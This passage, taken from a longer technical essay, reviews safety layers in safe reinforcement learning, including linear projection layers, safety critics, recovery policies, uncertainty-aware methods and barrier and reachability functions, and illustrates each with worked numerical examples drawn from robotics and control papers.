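Dividing every sensitivity by a thousand leaves this correction unchanged. Suppose the robot is far from any hazard and the network outputs sensitivities of (0.001, 0), which are only noise. If the policy proposes (1, 0.5), the predicted cost is 0.001, and a layer with a limit of 0.1 does not change the action. A layer with a limit of zero changes it to (0, 0.5). It would make the same correction if the sensitivities were (1, 0) and the danger were real.

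If the benchmark's software follows its published formula, the layer would therefore interfere with about half of all proposed actions, even in open space. That would fit the lower rewards and might also explain some of the trouble with legged robots. An ant walks by coordinating eight joint torques, and arbitrary changes to them could disrupt its gait and leave it stuck in a hazard. A test with a slightly higher limit would show whether this is right, but *GUARD* reports results only for a limit of zero.

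### Pushing a box past obstacles

In both of these comparisons, the layer was trained differently than in the original method. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, followed the original more closely. They trained the cost model on a million steps of random actions before starting reinforcement learning with the layer in place. The task was PointPush1 from Safety Gym, in which a small robot pushes a box to a goal while avoiding obstacles.

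In tests by Yang and colleagues, the linear layer did no better than their own method on either reward or cost. They report these results only as training curves, so there are no exact scores to compare. They attribute the layer's performance to the difficulty of fitting an accurate cost function.

Their own method had a large advantage, though. Its policy chooses a nearby position for the robot to reach, and a planner works out a path there that keeps a set distance from every obstacle. The planner receives the obstacles' positions, with some measurement noise, and information about which objects the robot may touch. The linear layer has to learn all of this from examples. In the final evaluation, the planner-based method got the box to the goal in 84 per cent of episodes with zero cost, but this result reflects the value of knowing the constraints at least as much as the weakness of the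 layer.

The planner is also slow, taking 83 milliseconds per action on average, compared with 0.17 milliseconds for the ordinary policy networks in the same study.

### How fair the tests were

The biggest departure from the original method is the cost signal. Dalal's team gave the layer distances to walls, while Zhang and colleagues gave it a binary cost, which a linear model fits badly. They chose the binary cost deliberately because a distance signal has to be designed separately for each task, which they argue relies too much on expert knowledge and is sometimes impractical. This is reasonable for comparing methods when only a binary label is available, but the 2018 claim was about measured signals, so these scores don't contradict it.

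A binary cost also removes the layer's margin. In the original experiments, the margin let the layer act before the ball or the ship reached a wall. With a binary cost, a model that predicts only the next step can detect a hazard at most one step ahead. Lowering the limit makes the layer stricter about predicted cost but doesn't make it act any further from the hazard.

The shared limit of 0.1 does not treat the methods equally, because it applies only to the next step's cost for the linear layer, but to a discounted sum of future costs or the chance of a future violation for the other methods. *SafeRL-Kit*, an earlier paper by the same team, used 0.02 for the linear layer and 0.1 for everything else. The later paper tests how sensitive the Lagrangian methods and the Unrolling Safety Layer are to their settings, but does not test this for the linear layer. Better settings might have improved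 the linear layer's scores, although probably not enough to close a gap such as 7.0 against 0.02 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues used the linear layer as a baseline for a new method of their own, and so did Yang and colleagues. Researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than into tuning the baselines.

### What the tests can and can't separate

The layer could have failed because the robots' motion is nonlinear in the action, because it predicts only one step ahead, because the cost was binary, or because its cost model was still learning while the policy trained. The tests narrow down these causes a little.

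Training the model alongside the policy can't fully explain the poor results. Yang and colleagues finished training their model before training the policy and still got poor results, though on a single task.

Nonlinear motion can't be the whole explanation either. In Stabilization, the action is a force on the cart, and over a short step the pole's angular velocity changes almost exactly in proportion to that force. Yet the layer removed fewer than half of the unsafe steps. The four-legged robots are further evidence. Both benchmarks have one with eight joint torques, and the layer greatly reduced unsafe steps when the constraint was a speed limit but multiplied them when it was a set of hazards. A speed limit may be easier because a robot that is running too fast already has a cost of 1, which the layer can use to detect the problem, and the robot can usually slow down without planning a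 route.

The type of robot clearly matters, however. *GUARD* used the same kind of cost and the same limit for all nine robots, and the layer helped some and harmed others. The walker and the ant trained for 1,000 epochs instead of the usual 200, but they did so both with and without the layer. The comparison can't show which property of the robot is responsible. Legged robots have more joints, more nonlinear dynamics and frequent contact with the ground. They also need many steps to change direction, so a layer that looks only one step ahead would work poorly on them even if its predictions were perfect.

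*GUARD* tries to isolate the effect of linearity by comparing the linear layer with the Unrolling Safety Layer, but the two layers differ in two ways. The Unrolling Safety Layer uses an unrestricted network, and that network predicts long-term cost instead of the next step's cost. The comparison therefore doesn't show which difference hurt the ant's results. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of these two layers has the same problem.

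Zhang and colleagues also raised the Unrolling Safety Layer's limit on discounted future cost from 0.1 to 1 on the Stabilization task, and the layer no longer reached zero violations. They describe the change as reducing the limit to a one-step constraint. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of foresight, because the change also made the limit ten times looser. With their discount factor of 0.99, a policy that is unsafe on one step in every hundred has an expected discounted cost of 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the new limit allows it. Some violations were therefore to be expected, however far ahead the layer predicted costs.

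The effects of foresight and binary cost are hard to separate even in principle, because a distance signal with a margin already provides some foresight. Running the linear layer twice on the same task, once with a binary cost and once with a distance and a margin, could help separate them. Adding an unrestricted network that predicts only the next step's cost would isolate the effect of linearity. None of the three studies includes either comparison.

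## Training data and predictions outside it

Even on a task that suits a linear model, a safety layer can be badly wrong if its training data came from the wrong states or actions. The layer matters most in states close to a limit, where its cost model has to predict the effects of both the action the policy proposes and the one that replaces it. Recorded data often contains few examples of either.

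### Variety matters more than fit

Suppose the server hall is at 26.9 °C, just under its limit. Operators try to keep it cooler than that, so their logs contain few hours near this temperature, and the fans were probably at full speed during most of those hours. A model can learn from these logs how full fan speed affects a nearly overheated hall, but it can learn almost nothing about the effect of slowing the fans.

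For a single action and a model with a drift term, the standard error of the fitted sensitivity is approximately

$$\text{SE}(\hat g) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}{\sqrt{n}\;\text{sd}(a)},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the standard deviation of the part of the signal that the model can't predict, $n$ is the number of transitions recorded in similar states, and $\text{sd}(a)$ is the spread of the actions taken in those states. The table assumes 100 transitions, noise of 0.01 and a true sensitivity of 0.1.

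| Actions in the data | Spread of actions | Prediction error on the data | Standard error of the sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 0.58 | about 0.01 | 0.0017 |
| Nearly constant | 0.02 | about 0.01 | 0.05 |

A designer couldn't tell the two data sets apart from the prediction error alone. But if the layer has to change an action by 0.5, its prediction of the effect is typically off by 0.0009 with the first data set and by 0.025 with the second.

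This also helps explain why Dalal and colleagues got a better fit but a less safe layer when they kept the same random action throughout each episode. Suppose a ball moves diagonally under a constant action of (0.5, 0.5), getting 0.05 closer to the right-hand wall at each step. Sensitivities of (0.1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.05) all predict that movement exactly, but only the first pair is correct. When the ball got too close to the right-hand wall, a layer with the second pair would change the ball's vertical speed instead of its horizontal speed. Drawing a new action at every step makes the motion harder to predict, but it shows which entry of the action moves the ball in which direction.

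### States that random actions miss

Independent random actions largely cancel out, so they don't take the system far from where it started. Suppose a vehicle starts at rest and its acceleration is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 every 0.1 seconds. Ignoring friction, its velocity after 10 seconds has a standard deviation of 0.58 × 0.1 × √100 = 0.58. A policy that accelerates at full power for 10 seconds reaches a velocity of 10, about 17 times higher, and a cost model trained on the random data has no examples of a vehicle braking from that speed.

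Dalal's team avoided much of this problem by starting each random episode at a random position in a small box, but operators can't start a chiller plant in a random state.

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) tested random exploration on a task in which a cart must swing a pole upright and earns little reward until it succeeds. Uniformly random actions didn't produce a good enough model of the dynamics, and the resulting policy achieved almost nothing. Exploration aimed at states where the model was uncertain did much better.

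A designer can also combine lasting and short-lived randomness. To collect initial data for *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) ran a stabilizing controller and added pink noise, which is random noise whose successive values are correlated. At every second step, they replaced the action with a uniformly random one. The pink noise carries the system away from its usual states, while the replacements add variety to the actions. They needed 30,000 steps of this data for a cart balancing a pole, which has one action dimension, and 4 million for a simulated two-legged walker, which has six. The walker needed so many because the model has to be accurate over a large part of the six-dimensional action space in each state.

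Dalal's team ended each episode at the first violation to imitate a plant with a backup controller, which leaves another gap in the training data. The data can include the step that crosses the limit, but no step that starts beyond it, so it has no examples of recovery. With a binary cost, each episode also has at most one unsafe step. In 1,000 episodes of 300 steps, a model that always predicted zero cost would be right at least about 99.7 per cent of the time.

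The margin filled part of this gap in the Ball tasks because the random episodes continued past the layer's limit until the ball reached the true limit. In a plant, a designer can get the same benefit by setting the layer's limit below the temperature at which the backup takes over.

### Training once or alongside the policy

Dalal's team trained the model once, before training the policy. Training the two together lets the model learn from new states as the policy reaches them, but early in training it isn't yet accurate enough to keep the agent safe.

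Zhang's team left the linear layer off for the first fifth of training. In their tasks with camera images, As and colleagues allowed 200,000 steps without any safety requirement, less than 5 per cent of the total. They compare this to collecting the first data under supervision. Such supervision is reasonable for a small robot in a laboratory, but harder to arrange for a chiller plant with customers.

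Continued training should also use the corrected action, since that is the one that affected the temperature. Suppose the policy proposes cutting fan speed by 20 points, and the layer reduces the cut to 16. The temperature rises by 0.8 °C, from 26.2 °C to 27 °C. If the software records the proposed cut of 20 points, the model learns a sensitivity of 0.8 / 20 = 0.04 °C per point instead of 0.05. From 26.2 °C, the layer will then allow a cut of 20 points, which takes the hall to 27.2 °C. Eisele and colleagues avoid this error by training their model on the corrected action.

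Even with correct records, the layer limits what the model can learn, because it blocks actions predicted to be unsafe and their outcomes are never observed. If the model underestimates the danger of an action, the plant's response soon shows the error, possibly through a violation. If it overestimates the danger, the layer keeps blocking a safe action, so there is no data from that action to correct the prediction. Smaller, permitted actions in the same state can partly correct a linear model because they provide data on its slope. An unrestricted network may learn little about large actions from small ones.

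### Caution where data are thin

Since no data set covers every situation, several methods estimate the model's uncertainty and make the controller more cautious where that uncertainty is high. The chiller controller did this with an ensemble. Another option is a Gaussian process, a regression method that gives a standard deviation with every prediction.

The designer of a Gaussian process chooses a kernel, a function that sets how closely the values at two inputs are related. A common kernel for inputs a distance $r$ apart is

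$$k(r) = e^{-r^2/2\ell^2},$$

where $\ell$ is the length scale. If the standard deviation is 1 everywhere before any data arrives, one exact measurement reduces it to $\sqrt{1 - k(r)^2}$ at a distance $r$. This is 0.47 at half a length scale, 0.80 at one length scale and 0.99 at two, where the measurement tells the model almost nothing.

RL-CBF, from *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019), uses a Gaussian process to learn how the real system differs from an engineer's equations of motion. Far from the data, a Gaussian process with a mean of zero predicts no difference, so the safety layer relies on the equations, with a large allowance for uncertainty. The equations also determine how actions affect the system, so the data must cover the relevant states but needs little variety of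 actions.

Gaussian processes are hard to apply to large data sets and camera images, so methods that use such data often use ensembles of neural networks. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where there is plenty of training data and differ elsewhere. But comparing the predictions can't reveal an error that all the networks share. For example, if the networks are all linear in the action, they all miss the same curvature, and their predictions can be similar but far too low.

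ActSafe, a method by As and colleagues, applies this caution to whole policies instead of correcting single actions. Before each episode, it looks for policies whose expected total cost stays within a set limit even under the worst model consistent with the data. During exploration, it picks the one that leads to the states where its predictions are most uncertain, so that it collects data there.

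As and colleagues tested the value of the uncertainty estimate on a pendulum and on a cart with a pole. ActSafe with a Gaussian process incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version that used only the mean prediction did incur safety costs, but later earned more reward. The two versions differed only in whether they used the uncertainty estimate, so the comparison isolates its effect. However, both control tasks involved small, smooth systems, which suit a Gaussian process.

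### A guarantee that assumes calibrated uncertainty

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use model uncertainty to decide when a backup policy should take over. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a conservative policy trained in a simulator or on old data. It also learns a model that predicts the next state and gives an uncertainty $\sigma(s,a)$ for each prediction. The pessimistic cost of an action is

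$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda \|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\right],$$

where the learned model simulates the action followed by the backup policy, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for uncertainty. SOOPER adds this to the cost already incurred in the episode. If the total is below the budget, the proposed action goes through. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

For example, ignore discounting and suppose that the budget is 10, the episode's accumulated cost is 3, and the model predicts a further cost of 4. If the uncertainty penalty is 2, the total is 9 and the action is allowed. In a less familiar state, where the penalty is 4, the total is 11 and the backup policy takes over.

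Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. The theorem assumes that:

- the noise in the dynamics is Gaussian and independent from one step to the next;
- the dynamics, reward and cost change no faster than known rates, and the dynamics belong to a class of smooth functions with a known bound on their complexity;
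- the backup policy meets the budget under every initially plausible model, and from every state it costs no more than the best policy that meets the budget;
- the uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics stay within $\beta\sigma$ of the prediction for every state and action and in every episode, where $\beta$ is a known multiplier.

The theorem limits the expected total cost but not the cost of each step. Wendl and colleagues list constraints on particular states as future work.

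The proof also needs a very large uncertainty penalty:

$$\lambda = \bar C\, \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $d_S$ is the number of state variables and $\bar C$ is at least the highest possible cost of a step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, four state variables, $\beta = 2$, noise of 0.1 and $\bar C = 1$, the penalty factor is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001 at every step would then add 594 to the pessimistic cost, although the true discounted cost could never exceed 100. With these values, the backup policy would run almost all the time until the model became extremely accurate. A smaller penalty would be more practical, but the theorem would no longer cover it. Wendl and colleagues tried several penalties on a cart with a pole, and found that larger ones kept costs within the budget more reliably, while smaller ones gave better performance.

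The experiments tested SOOPER with backup policies trained under the wrong dynamics, such as a pole of a different length. In five simulated tasks, the average cost stayed within the budget throughout training. The team also trained a real remote-controlled car to drive past three tyres, making 60 decisions per second. In five repeated experiments, the average cost again stayed within the budget, and the car finished with about twice the reward of its original policy. These results are strong, but they are partly due to the conservative backup policies, so they don't show how well calibrated the uncertainty estimates were.

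### When the error estimate is wrong

A guarantee like this depends on the model's error estimate instead of its predictions. This is an improvement because the estimate only has to be at least as large as the actual error. With an overestimate, the controller performs worse but stays safe. Recognizing an unfamiliar state is also often easier than predicting what will happen in it.

Underestimating the standard deviation of the prediction errors can cause violations, just as a bad prediction can. If the errors are normally distributed and their true standard deviation is twice the estimate, a margin of four estimated standard deviations is only two true standard deviations wide, which makes a violation at a corrected step about 700 times more likely.

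A Gaussian process makes this kind of error if its length scale is too long. Suppose the designer assumes a length scale twice the true one. At a distance of one true length scale from a measurement, the standard deviation should be 0.80, but the Gaussian process gives 0.47. Data can help the designer choose the length scale, but only if the function varies about as quickly in unexplored states as in explored ones, which isn't true of contact forces, for example.

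The plant can also change while its states still resemble the training data. Suppose clogged filters raise the server hall's sensitivity from 0.05 to 0.07 °C per point of fan speed removed, and nothing else changes. The sensor readings look the same as before, so every network in an ensemble still predicts 0.05. Their predictions all indicate that a 16-point cut is safe, but it takes the hall to 27.3 °C. Recalibrating the model on held-out data helps only if that data resembles the plant's later conditions.

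### Treating uncertainty as a failure

Eisele and colleagues use uncertainty more directly in their method, Dyna-SAuR. It repeats three steps:

1. An ensemble learns the dynamics from all the real data collected so far.
2. The safety layer trains entirely in simulated runs of this ensemble. A run fails if it enters an unsafe state or if the networks disagree too much about the next one.
3. The policy trains behind the layer, partly in the model and partly in the real environment. The real steps are added to the data for the next round.

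As the data grows, the model becomes certain about more states and actions, and the layer can allow more.

The layer chooses a flat boundary $w^\top a \ge b$ in each state and projects the proposed action onto the permitted side. It represents the boundary by a vector $u$ with a length between 0 and 1. The direction of $u$ gives $w$, and its length gives

$$b = (2\|u\|_2 - 1)\,\|w\|_1,$$

for actions between −1 and 1. If there is only one action, $u = 0.25$ permits actions of at least −0.5, and $u = 0.75$ permits only those of at least 0.5. Some action always remains available, so the projection always has a solution, although that doesn't mean the solution is safe.

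During training, the layer receives a reward of 1 for every step that is both safe and certain, and −100 if it leaves that region. A penalty on the length of $u$ discourages unnecessary restrictions. In simulation, 30 per cent of the cart's runs and 45 per cent of the walker's begin shortly before an earlier simulated failure. These runs supply the near-failure data that real logs lack, without risking equipment. Failures increased when every run started from ordinary states instead.

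In the cart task, the cart had to reach a goal near the end of its track without leaving the track or letting the pole tilt too far. None of Dyna-SAuR's 10 training runs had more than one failure. In both the cart and walker tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than a penalty method, an earlier learned layer, or a similar model-based algorithm without protection. The unprotected algorithm earned the most reward in both tasks.

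These counts leave out the initial data, which the team collected without safety constraints. Each later round used 40,000 real steps, so the walker's initial 4 million steps equal 100 rounds. The comparison is still fair because the alternatives' counts also leave out an initial period of the same length. Training a real walker would require a safe way to collect those steps, or existing logs with similar variety.

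Eisele and colleagues also checked whether the model was accurate where the ensemble was certain. For each of the first five rounds of one cart run, they compared the model's predictions with the true simulator's on two grids of 81 × 81 states, with 32 actions per state, or about 420,000 comparisons per round. The one-step error was below 0.01 wherever the ensemble counted as certain. The model was also accurate in a considerably larger region, so the uncertainty estimate was cautious.

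The grids left out the most demanding states. One varied the cart's position and speed while the pole stood upright and still. The other varied the pole's angle and speed while the cart stood still at the centre of the track. Neither included the cart moving fast with the pole leaning, which is necessary to reach the goal quickly. The simulator's dynamics also stayed the same throughout, so the check can't show whether the estimate would remain reliable if they changed. Wendl and colleagues did change the dynamics between pretraining and later learning, but they measured costs and rewards, not how often the true next state fell outside the predicted range.

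## Layers that predict long-term cost

An accurate cost model doesn't help if preventing a violation takes longer than the layer looks ahead. Suppose a car is heading for a barrier at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second every second. The layer checks an action every half second. The safety signal is the distance to the barrier, which must stay above zero. The policy never proposes braking.

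| Distance now | Distance after one step without braking | Result of full braking from now on |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 30 m | stops 15 m before the barrier |
| 30 m | 20 m | stops 5 m before the barrier |
| 20 m | 10 m | hits the barrier at 8.9 m/s |
| 10 m | 0 m | hits the barrier at 15.5 m/s |

Even with a perfect cost model, a one-step layer allows the first three actions because the next distance is above zero each time. It first brakes at 10 metres, when braking can only make the crash less severe. The collision became unavoidable earlier, on the step from 30 metres to 20, because stopping from this speed takes 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.

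The safe set consists of the states from which some sequence of actions avoids violations forever. For this car, it contains every state in which the distance is greater than $v^2/16$, where $v$ is the speed. Every state in the set has at least one action that keeps the system in the set, so a layer that permits only such actions always has one available. Outside the set, a layer can only make the violation less severe.

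A fixed distance margin is a crude substitute because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Designers can write down the exact boundary for a car, but they usually have no such formula for a walking robot or a chiller plant, so they try to learn the boundary from data.

### Training a safety critic

A safety critic predicts the total future cost, or the chance of a future violation, after an action. It could learn from complete runs, but most methods update it after single steps, using its own prediction for the next step as part of the training target. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use the target

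$$y = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\, Q(s',a'),$$

where $c$ is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise, $Q$ is the critic, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the policy takes there. Training reduces the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and $y$. The factor $1-c$ reflects the rule that a run ends at its first violation. With $\gamma = 1$, an accurate critic gives the probability that a violation ever happens.

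Suppose a run ends in a crash and the critic starts at zero everywhere. The first update raises only the prediction for the crash itself, to 1. If $\gamma = 0.99$, the second update can raise the prediction for the step before the crash to 0.99, and the third can raise the prediction for the step before that to 0.98. If each pass through the data updates predictions only one step further back, the critic underestimates the danger 100 steps before the crash until it has made about 100 passes.

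Errors travel backwards in the same way. If the critic's prediction for the next state is 0.05 too low, the target for the current state is about 0.05 too low as well. If fitting adds a further error of up to $e$ at every step, the total can reach

$$e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \dots = \frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.001 per step can grow to an error of 0.1 in the predicted long-term cost, while a model that predicts only the next cost would be off by 0.001.

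When violations are rare, a critic can have a low training loss and still fail to predict them, as can a one-step model of a binary cost. A critic that predicts zero everywhere has no error on steps without a violation, because its target on those steps is 0.99 times its prediction for the next step, which is also zero.

A critic predicts what will happen if the current policy continues, so even an accurate one doesn't describe the safe set. At 30 metres the car can still stop, but a policy that never brakes will crash even if the layer brakes for one step. The critic therefore rates every action at that distance as dangerous, and it predicts less danger only as the policy learns to brake.

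### A limit on future cost and a limit on each step

Zhang and colleagues require the critic's discounted future cost to be at most $\delta$, and show what this implies for single steps. If

$$\delta \le \varepsilon\,\gamma^T,$$

then the expected cost is at most $\varepsilon$ at every step within the next $T$ steps, which they call the planning span. If the expected cost at some step within the span were more than $\varepsilon$, that step alone would add more than $\varepsilon\gamma^T$ to the discounted total, which would then exceed $\delta$.

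One example is a racing car that can avoid an obstacle if it starts to slow down 20 steps ahead. A planning span longer than 20 steps wouldn't change its best actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\gamma^{20}$ is 0.82, so keeping the chance of a violation below 1 per cent at each of those steps requires a limit of 0.0082 on discounted future cost.

The limit in their experiments was 0.1, which they describe as a span of at least 100 steps. For a violation that is certain to happen, the span is longer, about 229 steps. But $\gamma^{100}$ is 0.37, so an action with a 27 per cent chance of causing a violation 100 steps later can still pass the check. The bound also assumes an exact critic. If the critic's estimate is 0.05 too low, the same check allows a 41 per cent chance.

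### Redrawing the action

The simplest use of a critic is to score several actions and choose among them. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train the critic to overestimate the chance of failure, by adding a term to its loss:

$$\alpha\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

Minimizing this term lowers predictions for recorded actions and raises them for actions drawn from the current policy $\pi$. The two effects roughly cancel for actions that are common in both the data and the policy. Actions that are likely under the policy but missing from the data get a higher predicted risk.

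The layer is meant to draw actions until one has a predicted risk below a threshold, but in practice it draws 100 and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk, even if none passes. This tends to select actions whose risk the critic underestimates. Suppose all 100 actions have a true failure chance of 0.20, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest prediction will then be about 0.075, low enough to pass a threshold of 0.1. Similar actions usually have similar errors, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it is still a good reason to bias the critic towards overestimating risk.

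The team also proves a bound on the chance of failure after each policy update, which holds with high probability:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2k}\,A}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\chi$ is the permitted chance, $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate. In the last term, which accounts for the change in the policy, $k$ limits the size of each update, and $A$ is the largest average change in risk, over all states, from acting once with the new policy instead of the old. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $k = 0.0001$ and $A = 0.01$, this term is 1.4. A bound above 1 on a probability is useless, so the theorem guarantees little unless the overestimate is sizeable or the update is very small.

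The experiments are more encouraging. On five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs, the method cut failure rates by up to half compared with earlier methods. Failures still happened when the permitted chance of failure was zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The critic learns about danger only from failures that have already occurred, so an agent that starts without data has to fail a few times before the critic can predict failures.

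### Switching to a recovery policy

When the predicted risk of a proposed action exceeds the limit, Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al.) hands control to a recovery policy trained to minimize that risk. The critic predicts the risk of the task policy and recovery policy acting together, so it assigns low risk to states from which the recovery policy can escape. This brings the critic closer to describing the safe set, and how close depends on how good the recovery policy is.

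The team trained both the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations before the task began. For navigation, they collected these by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle. For a task in which an arm pulls one block out from among others, they added noise to the arm's movements near the block, where toppling was likely. They used 20,000 recorded steps for this task, but 1,000 were enough for good results. Performance was much worse without this pretraining. Collecting the recordings means causing some violations under supervision, which may be acceptable for blocks on a table.

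In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The team finds this encouraging, because a human could take over at that point if a recovery policy were hard to learn. It also means the critic had usually detected the danger, but its warning came too late or the recovery policy responded badly. A correct warning can come too late for any driver to use, for example if the critic first raises the alarm when the car is 20 metres from the barrier.

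The choice of recovery policy matters. On the two block tasks, a version that planned ahead with a learned model of the dynamics did much better than one that only followed the critic's gradient. The team suspects that planning compensates for errors in the critic. Zhang and colleagues also name the critic's estimation error as the main reason for Recovery RL's weak results in their tests. They add that the agent can get stuck at the edge of the safe region when the task policy steers towards it and the recovery policy steers back.

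### Projecting onto a linearized critic

A critic can also replace the one-step cost model in the projection formula. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, did this for a budget $d_0$ on the expected total cost of a run. They start from a baseline policy that meets the budget. If its expected cost is $D_B$, the layer can spend what is left, and it allows the same amount at each step:

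$$\tilde\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)(d_0 - D_B).$$

The discounted sum of these allowances over an endless run is exactly $d_0 - D_B$. At each step, the critic's prediction for the corrected action may exceed its prediction for the baseline action $a_B$ by at most $\tilde\varepsilon$. The team replaces the critic by a straight line with its slope $g$ at the baseline action. The nearest acceptable action is then

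$$a^* = a_{\text{prop}} - \left[\frac{g^\top(a_{\text{prop}} - a_B) - \tilde\varepsilon}{g^\top g}\right]^+ g.$$

Suppose the budget is 10, the baseline policy uses 4 and $\gamma = 0.99$, so the allowance is 0.06. If the baseline action is 0.2, the slope is 0.5 and the policy proposes 0.8, the predicted extra cost is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, which is 0.24 over the allowance. The correction is 0.24 / 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.48, and the layer subtracts this from the proposed action to get 0.32. The published formula has a plus sign where solving the problem gives a minus. Adding the correction would raise the action to 1.28 and the predicted extra cost to 0.54.

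The critic predicts long-term cost, but the linear approximation is reliable only near the baseline action, so the layer may correct actions poorly when the policy has moved far from its baseline. The layer also limits only the expected total cost, so it can permit a violation on a particular step.

On simulated running and navigation tasks, the method quickly brought the cost below its limit. On a simulated office robot task, where cost measured the energy of collisions, this method and all the others compared stayed above the limit even after training. Chow and colleagues attribute this to errors in the learned functions, randomness in the task, and an overly strict limit. They also ran the projection version on a real robot, which drove 500 metres through an office while avoiding people and furniture. The robot sometimes stayed where it was when it found no clear path.

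### Repeated gradient steps

The Unrolling Safety Layer works with the critic's full shape. While the predicted future cost is over the limit, it moves the action a small step in the direction that lowers the prediction fastest:

$$a_{k+1} = a_k - \frac{\eta}{Z_k}\,\nabla_a\big[Q_c(s,a_k) - \delta\big]^+,$$

where $Q_c$ is the critic and $Z_k$ is the size of the largest entry of the gradient. Dividing by $Z_k$ avoids the instability that Dalal's team had with gradient steps. With $\eta = 0.05$, no entry of the action changes by more than 0.05 per step, whatever the size of the gradient.

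Zhang and colleagues allow 20 steps, so each entry of the proposed action can change by at most 1, half of its range from −1 to 1. The search can also stop at an action that is only locally best. It therefore needs a good starting point, so they train the policy with a penalty whenever the critic's prediction exceeds the limit. They tested the search and the penalty separately on two tasks. The table shows the share of unsafe steps.

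| Version | SpeedLimit | PathTracking |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 95.3% | 24.2% |
| Correction alone | 38.9% | 0.62% |
| Trained policy alone | 5.1% | 0.49% |
| Both | 0.6% | 0.09% |

On SpeedLimit, most of the safety improvement came from training the policy. A four-legged robot that has learned only to run fast proposes actions far from any safe one, so small corrections rarely make them safe. Once training had brought the proposals closer, the layer removed most of the remaining unsafe steps, usually within five gradient steps. On PathTracking, either training or correction was nearly enough for safety, but correction alone earned about 12 per cent less reward than the two combined.

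### Barrier and reachability functions

A safety critic counts future violations under a particular policy. Barrier and reachability functions describe which states are safe under the best available actions.

A barrier function $h$ is at least zero on the set of states where the layer is meant to keep the system. The layer permits an action only if $h(s') \ge (1-\eta)h(s)$, the condition that RL-CBF uses. This keeps the system in the set indefinitely, provided that every state in the set has an available action that meets the condition. For the car, $d - v^2/16$ is a valid barrier, where $d$ is the distance and $v$ is the speed. At 30 metres and 20 metres per second it equals 5, and after half a second of full braking the car is at 21 metres and 16 metres per second, where the function still equals 5. Distance alone isn't a valid barrier. At 20 metres and the same initial speed, with $\eta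 = 0.1$, the next distance would have to be at least 18 metres, but full braking leaves only 11.

An error in a learned barrier moves the boundary of the safe set. Suppose the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, but the training data came from a dry road where it could brake at 10, so the fitted barrier is $d - v^2/20$. At 22 metres and 20 metres per second, the barrier equals 2, although the car can no longer stop in time. Under full braking the barrier falls to 0.2 and then to −1.2, so it turns negative only after the last chance to brake has passed.

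Reachability analysis calculates the boundary from the constraint and the dynamics. The designer supplies a function $\ell(s)$ that is negative in failed states, such as the distance to the barrier. The value of a state is the lowest $\ell$ that the system will reach if it takes the best possible actions from then on:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

For the car at 20 metres per second, $V$ is 15 at a distance of 40 metres, 5 at 30 and −5 at 20. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) calls the states where $V$ is negative by their standard name, the backward reachable set. From any of these states, the system will fail whatever it does. Because $V$ uses a minimum instead of a sum, a failure ten steps away counts as much as one on the next step.

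To handle more than a few state variables, learned versions approximate $V$ with a neural network and reinforcement learning. They usually add a discount so that training converges to a single answer:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

The discount makes the value too high. At 20 metres the true value is −5, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ the discounted equation gives +0.03, so a layer would treat a doomed car as safe. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it gives −4.5. A layer can also allow for such errors by switching to the safest action before the value reaches zero, using a threshold like the one in *When World Models Lie* (2026). Here a threshold of 1 metre would catch the doomed car even with $\gamma = 0.9$.

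### Safety learned from images

Some failures are easy to recognize but hard to express as a distance. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the example of a robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets. A camera shows when sweets are on the table, but if the arm has pulled the bottom of the bag up too fast, a spill may be inevitable before any sweet has left the bag.

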